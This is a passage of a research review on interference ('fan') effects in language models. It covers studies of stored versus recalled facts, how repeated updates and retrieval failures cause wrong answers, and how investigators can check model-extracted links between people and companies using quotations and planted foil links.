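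References with invented titles are not hallucinated associations, and the audit was not designed to find real papers credited to the wrong authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a computing education reference with a real title and conference but entirely wrong authors. The listed authors were all prominent scholars in the field who had published nothing together that year. The study confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, too few to tell whether prominent scholars are especially likely to be falsely credited.

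### Missing facts and facts that the model fails to produce

Interference can explain an error only if the model has stored the correct fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests whether models have stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers gave each model the original passage up to where the answer appears and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question. They counted a fact as encoded if most of the model's eight attempts at either task were right. They counted it as recalled only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, the model had to say where the band Oasis played its first concert and which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club.

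For Gemini-3-Pro, popularity made much more difference to recall than to storage.

| Source of the fact | Encoded | Recalled directly, if encoded | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed fifth of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | 11.3 points |
| Least-viewed fifth of pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 20.1 points |

Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of this model's difficulty with obscure pages. The result also strengthens the objection to a simple fan account, since popular subjects keep their advantage even among facts the model has stored. However, a model may store a frequently repeated fact more firmly, and the test only measures whether the fact passes a threshold. The passage may also contain hints that allow an informed guess.

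Reasoning added more points for the obscure pages, but they had more room for improvement. It recovered about 73% of the facts that the model had failed to recall for popular pages, and 55% for obscure ones. This difference would be expected if more of the failures on popular pages came from competing facts that reasoning can rule out. It would also be expected if the model stored facts about popular pages more firmly, so it only weakly supports a fan account.

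On open questions, GPT-5 also recalled more of the encoded facts when the question followed the order of the original text (82.9%) than when it reversed that order (74%). Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. If the second entity in a text usually has fewer facts associated with it than the first, as a small club has fewer than a famous band, the fan effect should make reversed questions easier. This fits the multiple-choice results but not the open-question results. However, the study did not count the facts about each entity, and the wrong options may have been easier to reject in one direction.

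*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* tests whether a model that answers a question incorrectly can get it right when the question is rephrased without added hints. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on two sets of factual questions, rephrasing each question the models got wrong ten times. The models then answered correctly at least once in 62% of cases. In 2%, they never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once, and in the remaining 36% they did neither.

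A model may recover an answer that it hasn't stored firmly. For the typical question in the first group, only about 17% of Gemma's answers and 13% of Llama's were right across 30 rephrasings. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right on each independent attempt would have a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. According to the paper, more rephrasings can also move errors out of the persistent group but never into it.

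When one of the instructions allowed the model to say that it didn't know, persistent confident errors fell from 36% to 4%, and admissions of uncertainty rose to 32%. Many of the persistent errors were therefore guesses, made because the instructions asked only for an answer. The share of recoverable errors barely changed. Interference is most likely among these recoverable errors, but the test does not show whether a wrong answer came from another fact about the subject, a popular alternative or difficult wording.

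### What could separate the explanations

Four explanations remain for a wrong answer about a real subject, and more than one may apply to the same error.

| Explanation | Typical wrong answer | What should make errors more common |
|---|---|---|
| Fan | Another fact about the subject | More different facts about the subject, with the tested fact equally frequent |
| Answer frequency | A well-known entity of the right kind | A more frequent wrong answer, whatever the subject |
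| Co-occurrence | Something that text often mentions with the subject | More mentions of the two together |
| Guessing | A common answer to this type of question | No stored fact that answers the question |

The evidence that popularity raises accuracy mostly reflects how often facts appear in training data. Guessing explains the birthplace results well, and a preference for frequent answers could explain the results on prominent scholars. Co-occurrence probably contributes to some confident errors about films and songs. A fan effect remains possible but has the least support, mainly because nobody measured fan in these studies.

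Fan and co-occurrence are the hardest to tell apart, since both involve other things the model has learned about the subject. They differ in how the competing mentions are spread. One film might appear 100 times with its producer, while another appears five times with each of 20 crew members. Both have 100 competing mentions, but co-occurrence predicts more errors for the first film, because it has one strong competing association, while fan predicts more for the second, because it has more associations.

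To make such comparisons, researchers need a model with public training data. *LMEnt* (2025) provides tools that find more mentions of an entity in such data than a search for its name does. Researchers also need a separate count of facts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) counted how many verified facts in a database had a given entity as their answer. This count correlated only moderately with the entity's frequency in Wikipedia, at 0.41 or 0.31 depending on the measure. For example, the database linked at least 15 facts to Dell Technologies, but the sampled text mentioned the company only once. A study could therefore separate fact count from frequency, although this count measures the fan of the answer, not of the subject.

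Academic authors would be good test cases, because databases list their papers and each paper's citation count. The invented authors below differ in fan but are alike in some other ways.

| Author | Papers | Citations of each paper | Total citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One famous paper | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Many papers | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| One ordinary paper | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Researchers could ask a model whether each author wrote a given paper, using equally cited papers by other people as false examples. The comparisons work as in the proposed training experiment with invented people: the second and third authors match in fact frequency, and the first and second match in total citations. But a prolific author is also more likely to have written any given paper, so the test would have to include topics that author has never worked on.

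Two further controls would help to identify guesses. First, researchers could ask the same question about an invented film or player. If the model gives the same director or city as it did for the real one, its answer probably doesn't depend on anything it learned about the real film or player. Second, they could rephrase the question and keep only the facts that the model can produce reliably under at least some wordings.

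*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) shows how to analyse several causes together. It asks models which of two entities has the larger value, such as which of two mountains is higher. For each pair, it records whether popularity, word associations, the order of the names and the model's own numerical estimates favour the right answer. The pairs are balanced so that no cue favours the right answer more often than another. A study of factual errors could add the number of facts about each subject and check whether it still predicts errors after accounting for the other causes.

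## Reading documents that name the same people again and again

The facts about a name are much easier to count in a set of documents than in a model's training data. Such counts are useful when people use models to search case files, archives or company records for links, such as which of several hundred people had dealings with which companies. The names that interest an investigator most are often the ones that appear in the most documents. If the fan effect carries over from lists to documents, a model is also most likely to report false links for these names.

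### Many facts or many copies

A name can recur because documents link it to many facts or because they repeat the same fact. Suppose one director appears in 40 filings, each for a different company, and another appears in only one filing, but the archive holds 40 copies of it. Both names occur 40 times, but the first director has a fan of 40 and the second a fan of one. The copies raise only fact frequency. E-mail archives contain many such copies because each reply may quote the whole exchange before it.

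The experiments with GPT-4.1 do not show whether the first director would have more false links than the second, because names with a higher fan were also repeated more often.

Copies can cause a different problem when a system first searches the archive and gives the model only the few records that match best, as many systems do. In *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with a travel-planning agent that had to act on the latest valid information. They kept the question and the right answer fixed and added up to eight records. The added records were neutral or unrelated, repeated the old history, or gave conflicting values for the same detail. The search returned three records.

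Neutral additions had little effect, but repeats and conflicting values both made the agent much less likely to adopt the valid update. Searching by exact words was especially sensitive to repeated wording, while searching by meaning was hurt more by large numbers of related records. Copies can therefore keep the right document out of the prompt, even if they would not confuse a model that read everything. When a search returns three records, three copies of an outdated filing can fill all three places. Removing duplicates before the search should help, though this is an inference from the experiment, not a result.

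### One name with many values in turn

Records about a company often change. A company may have had ten directors in succession, so the documents link ten names to it, but only one is the right answer to a question about the current director.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested a simple version of this. They gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools". Each category received between 3 and 400 values, randomly mixed with updates to the other categories, and the model had to give the last value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of values, so it dropped about as much between 4 and 40 values as between 40 and 400. The errors were mostly earlier values of the same category. At 400 values, the largest models still had relatively high accuracy, while all but one of the medium-sized ones had dropped to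 zero.

Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun kept the prompt length constant, so longer text can't be the whole cause. Instructions to forget the earlier values barely helped. When the updates came in a strict sequence instead of a random mixture, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a limit that differed between models, then dropped sharply.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models similar streams, with up to 300 values per category, and asked for either the first value or the latest. With three values, average accuracy was 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Older values therefore interfered with recall of newer ones more than newer values interfered with recall of older ones. People in comparable experiments usually show the opposite pattern. *M³Eval* (2026) reports that the two kinds of interference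 were about equally strong when models watched two similar videos, so the asymmetry may depend on the material.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. On a summary score with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest values, while the reasoning model o1 scored 186 for first values and only 22 for latest values. One small Llama model got none of the first values right when each category had three values, but 76% right when each had 300, so something other than interference must have affected its answers.

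When each category had three values, wrong answers about the latest one came mostly from the beginning of the stream. With many values, their average position was in the middle, as it would be if the model had picked an earlier value at random.

For hallucinated associations, the kinds of error matter more than the number of errors. Chattaraj and Raj sorted 5,409 wrong answers about first values and 9,753 about latest values, including some from 15 additional models.

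| Type of wrong answer | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value of the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value of a different category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that was not in the prompt | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A nearly correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

In company records, the second row would correspond to naming a former director as the current one, a link that was once real. The third row would correspond to naming another company's director, which is a hallucinated association. Such errors were very rare in the experiment, but the materials made them easy to avoid. A hammer is obviously a tool and not a style of art, whereas almost any person could be a director of almost any company. Repeating the experiment with interchangeable names would show how much this helped.

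Two studies looked for the source of such errors inside the models. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) found that pretrained models became less accurate as they had to track more items, and that recent items biased their answers. Yet a transformer with two layers could learn the tasks perfectly, so the basic design does not make the errors inevitable. The pretrained models held several items in overlapping representations and had to suppress the irrelevant ones, rather than simply copying the right item from the prompt. Performance improved when the researchers suppressed information about the items' content, which supports the idea that the overlap causes errors.

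Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 models of 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The task was to identify whether each item in a sequence matched the one a fixed number of positions earlier. Errors were concentrated on items that had appeared at a neighbouring position instead. These items resemble recombined foils because they had appeared in the sequence, but not at the position being tested. When the models missed a true match, the parts of the attention mechanism that carried out the task had usually still attended to the right item. If the same happens with long documents, a model could attend to the right filing and still give the wrong name.

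### When the search fails first

A model can't report a link correctly if the search never returns the document that states it. *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* compares a failure of this kind to the fan effect. The agent in the study, a model with 2 billion parameters, answered biology questions using a store of written knowledge. Whenever it failed, a larger model added entries to the store and the agent tried again.

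Each entry described a piece of knowledge, along with the goal and situation in which it applied. The search compared these descriptions with the agent's current goal and notes. After 27 problems, the store held 188 entries, and the agent had averaged 3.1 rounds per problem. On the 28th problem, the agent still had no correct answer after 150 rounds. The search often failed to return the new entries and sometimes returned irrelevant ones.

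The comparison with the fan effect is plausible because many entries applied to the same general goal of solving a problem, so one cue led to many of them. The repeated repairs may also have made this worse by adding similar entries. But the evidence is one failure on one problem, and nobody measured how retrieval changed with the number of entries per goal. Ding and colleagues' experiments are also a reason for caution, because the size of the store had little effect by itself.

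In *The Interference Gap*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) varied fan directly in tests of search programs, using 200 names at each of four fan levels. They counted a search as correct if the right sentence ranked first. They also taught 60 person-place sentences to 112 people, then gave them a yes/no test in which the false sentences paired studied people with the wrong studied places.

| Fan | DPR, a search program | People |
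|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 82.4% |
| 4 | 58.2% | 71.8% |
| 8 | 44.7% | Not tested |

DPR compares the meaning of a query with the meaning of each passage. HippoRAG, which searches a network of the names in the documents, was less sensitive to fan than DPR, and its results were close to people's.

The comparison has a serious weakness. The researchers describe the query as a person's name, but a name alone can't identify which of that person's eight sentences is the right one. Choosing among them at random would succeed 12.5% of the time. DPR did better, so something else must have distinguished the right sentence. Even so, part of the decline may reflect only the growing number of equally good matches. People, by contrast, judged a complete sentence. The published slopes also don't fit the stated formula. People's d-prime fell from 2.84 at a fan of one to 1.67 at a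 fan of four, which implies a slope of 0.84, twice the reported 0.41.

An investigator usually wants all the documents about a person, so the search needs to return enough of them, in any order. If it returns ten passages and the person appears in 200, the model may never see the one that states a particular link. This makes real links harder to find, a different problem from the false alarms in the list experiments, which made false links harder to reject.

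### A thousand candidate links

Suppose an investigator has a model check 1,000 possible links between people and companies, of which the documents support 50. The table shows the expected results if the model made errors at the rates Cao and colleagues measured in GPT-4.1.

| | Fan of 1 | Fan of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Real links accepted, out of 50 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| False links accepted, out of 950 | 160.6 | 498.8 |
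| All accepted links | 209.1 | 548.2 |
| Share of accepted links that are real | 23% | 9% |

The model finds nearly all the real links in both cases, but most of the links it accepts are still false because there are 19 false candidates for every real one. If half of the candidates were real, 85% of the accepted links would be real at a fan of one and 65% at a fan of 20. For 90% of the accepted links to be real when only 50 of the 1,000 candidates are, the model could accept no more than about five false ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.6%.

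These figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not predict results for a current model or a real archive. GPT-4.1 did much better on a list of 32 facts. Even if every error it made on that list at a fan of one had been a false alarm, about 75% of the accepted links in this example would be real. The higher rates come from a test with 980 facts and nearly two thousand questions in a single context.

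Newer models may also make far fewer errors of this kind. *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026) compared models with people on statements that were repeated or subject to interference. With ordinary prompts, repetition barely helped the models and interference barely hurt them. Large models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never accepted false statements. The experiment did not raise the fan to 20, so it does not show that the fan effect has disappeared, but it suggests that such a model's false-alarm rate would be well below 52.5%.

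Unlike the lists, real documents surround a link with dates, roles and addresses, which should help a model tell one fact from another. But they also contain spelling variants and different people with the same name, which the lists did not. An investigator's candidate links also differ from random recombinations, because someone may suspect a link when two people worked in the same town, and that same detail may lead a model to rate the link as plausible.

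### Invented links in extracted records

Models can also extract links from documents without being given a list of candidates. They usually produce a knowledge graph, a network in which names are points and each link states a relation, such as a person's membership in a club.

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports an audit of 6,014 links that a research system extracted from its sources, of which 2.4% were faulty. The source gave no basis for 0.65% of the links, and it suggested most of the other faulty links without stating them. By comparison, 77% and 91% of the accepted links in the example above were false. Extraction may be safer because the model starts from a passage that states a link, while a yes/no question supplies the false pair. No one seems to have compared the two methods on the same documents.

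Older records are harder for models. In *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, Cai and O'Connor (2025) had seven models from 2024 extract club memberships from scanned social registers, books that list prominent people and their clubs. They then classified 280 false links from each of three places.

| Cause of the false link | Denver | Tennessee | Rhodesia |
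|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name that was already in the graph | 4% | 49% | 28% |
| Wrong name from the text that did not belong in the graph | 4% | 21% | 29% |
| Misspelled or garbled name | 73% | 26% | 23% |
| Two names merged into one | 19% | 0% | 18% |
| Invented name | 0% | 4% | 2% |

The first row is closest to a hallucinated association, since both names are real and belong in the graph but the book does not link them. It covers up to half of the errors, while invented names are rare. These figures are shares of the errors, not error rates, and the sample weighted weak and strong models equally.

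A model can falsely link two names just because they appear in the same passage. *GraphMERT* (2025) describes a model that listed mammography as a method for diabetes because one abstract mentioned both. For obesity and diabetes, the same approach produced seven different relations, including "part of" and "cause of". Diabetes is a highly connected term in medical texts, so these examples are consistent with errors clustering around such terms. But a few examples don't show whether rarer diseases have a lower error rate.

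Similar errors occur in summaries. *HALoGEN* (2025) manually checked 100 unsupported statements from summaries and found that wrong names and wrong relations were common. *NTS-CoT* (2026) reports that prompting methods against such errors mostly target summaries of single documents. When a model summarizes many documents, it has more opportunities to combine a person from one with an event from another, and the same name is also most likely to recur in different facts.

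No published study seems to report whether false links are concentrated among the most connected names. *When Memories Collide* found that interference in an agent's memory came mostly from a minority of stored items, but those items don't necessarily have many links. Counting the errors for each name would not settle the question. If a model proposes 200 links for one person, 10 of them false, and 10 links for another, one of them false, the first person has ten times as many false links but half the error rate.

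Extraction errors also distort the count of links. A misspelling splits one person's links between two names, and merging two people under one name combines their links. Researchers should therefore calculate fan from a verified graph, not the extracted one. The social registers would be suitable. In the Denver book, 358 people have 1,352 memberships in 248 clubs, an average of 3.8 clubs per person and 5.5 members per club. Researchers could check whether the model's error rate rises with the true number of clubs per person, although they would also have to account for entry length and how often each name appears.

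### Checking the links

The most practical safeguard is to require a quotation for each link. Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, built this into a system that extracted links from 2,000 climate science papers. Each link passed through three checks:

1. A program tested whether the relation was possible between the two kinds of things. For example, a climate model can have an atmospheric component, but the component can't have the model as its part.
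2. A program searched the paper for the quoted passage and discarded the link if the passage wasn't there.
3. A language model judged whether the passage supported the link.

The checks reduced 39,964 candidate links to 23,327, and 98.96% of the remaining links were correct by the study's measure. The quotation can't fully explain this result, because the first check removed the most candidates. The measure also depends on whether the passage supports the link, which is nearly the same criterion as the third check.

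Before any filtering, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the majority of three people on 97.7% of 1,000 links. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.80, where 1 is perfect. These figures imply that the passages supported about 94% of the unfiltered links. The system therefore improved an extraction that was already good, and its success rate is weak evidence of how well it would handle recombined foils with highly connected names.

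A real quotation can also accompany a false link. The abstract that mentioned diabetes and mammography would pass the second check, so someone or something still has to read the passage, which is much easier than searching a whole archive. *When Context Changes*, the study of variables that change repeatedly, notes that a prompt keeps both old and new statements visible, unlike human memory. A reader with the passage can also see its date, which helps to catch a former director presented as the current one.

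A second model can do some of the checking. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a system that kept a link only if two other models both accepted it. The system rejected 1,843 of 8,000 links from a textbook, but this number doesn't show how many of the remaining links were false or how many of the rejected ones were true. If the same familiar names mislead both models, their agreement is weak evidence that a link is real. Even if their errors were independent, requiring two acceptances at GPT-4.1's rates for a fan of 20 would raise the share of real links in the example only from 9% to 16%.

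The suggestion to check each link in a fresh context is an inference from GPT-4.1's long test, during which its false alarm rate rose from 12.7% to 64.9%. If 50 of 1,000 candidate links were real, then at the model's error rates, 28% of the links it accepted would be real early in the test and 7% late in the test. The model was about equally likely to accept a foil after answering "yes" as after answering "no", so it had not simply fallen into a habit of answering yes.

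Starting a new context for each question would remove the earlier questions, which may have caused the increase. It would not remove the original documents, and 28% is still low. Including only passages that mention the person or company in question might therefore help more, although the search may miss a passage that uses a nickname or an old company name. Nobody appears to have tested either method while varying fan.

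Investigators could measure the error rate in their own archive by adding recombined foils to the list of candidate links, without changing the documents. Each foil would pair a person and a company from the archive that no document connects. The foils should include names with few links and names with many, so that any fan effect would be visible. Investigators could also include known real links to measure how many the model misses.

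The two rates also give an estimate of how many real links the list contains:

real links = (A − f × N) / (h − f)

A is the number of accepted links, N the number of candidates, f the false-alarm rate and h the hit rate. In the example with a fan of one, the model accepts 209 of 1,000 candidates. With a false-alarm rate of 0.169 and a hit rate of 0.97, the formula gives (209 − 169)/0.801, or about 50 real links. An investigator would then know that roughly three quarters of the accepted links are false, but not which ones.

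Even if a model rejects all 100 foils in a test, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would add as many as 28 false links to the 50 real ones. Rejecting all of 600 foils would lower the limit to 0.5%, or about five false links. The estimate is reliable only if the foils are as plausible as the false candidates on the investigator's list. Random pairs may be too easy to reject if the listed candidates come from the same town or industry. Planted foils are standard in memory experiments, but no study seems to have tested them as a safeguard in searches of real documents.
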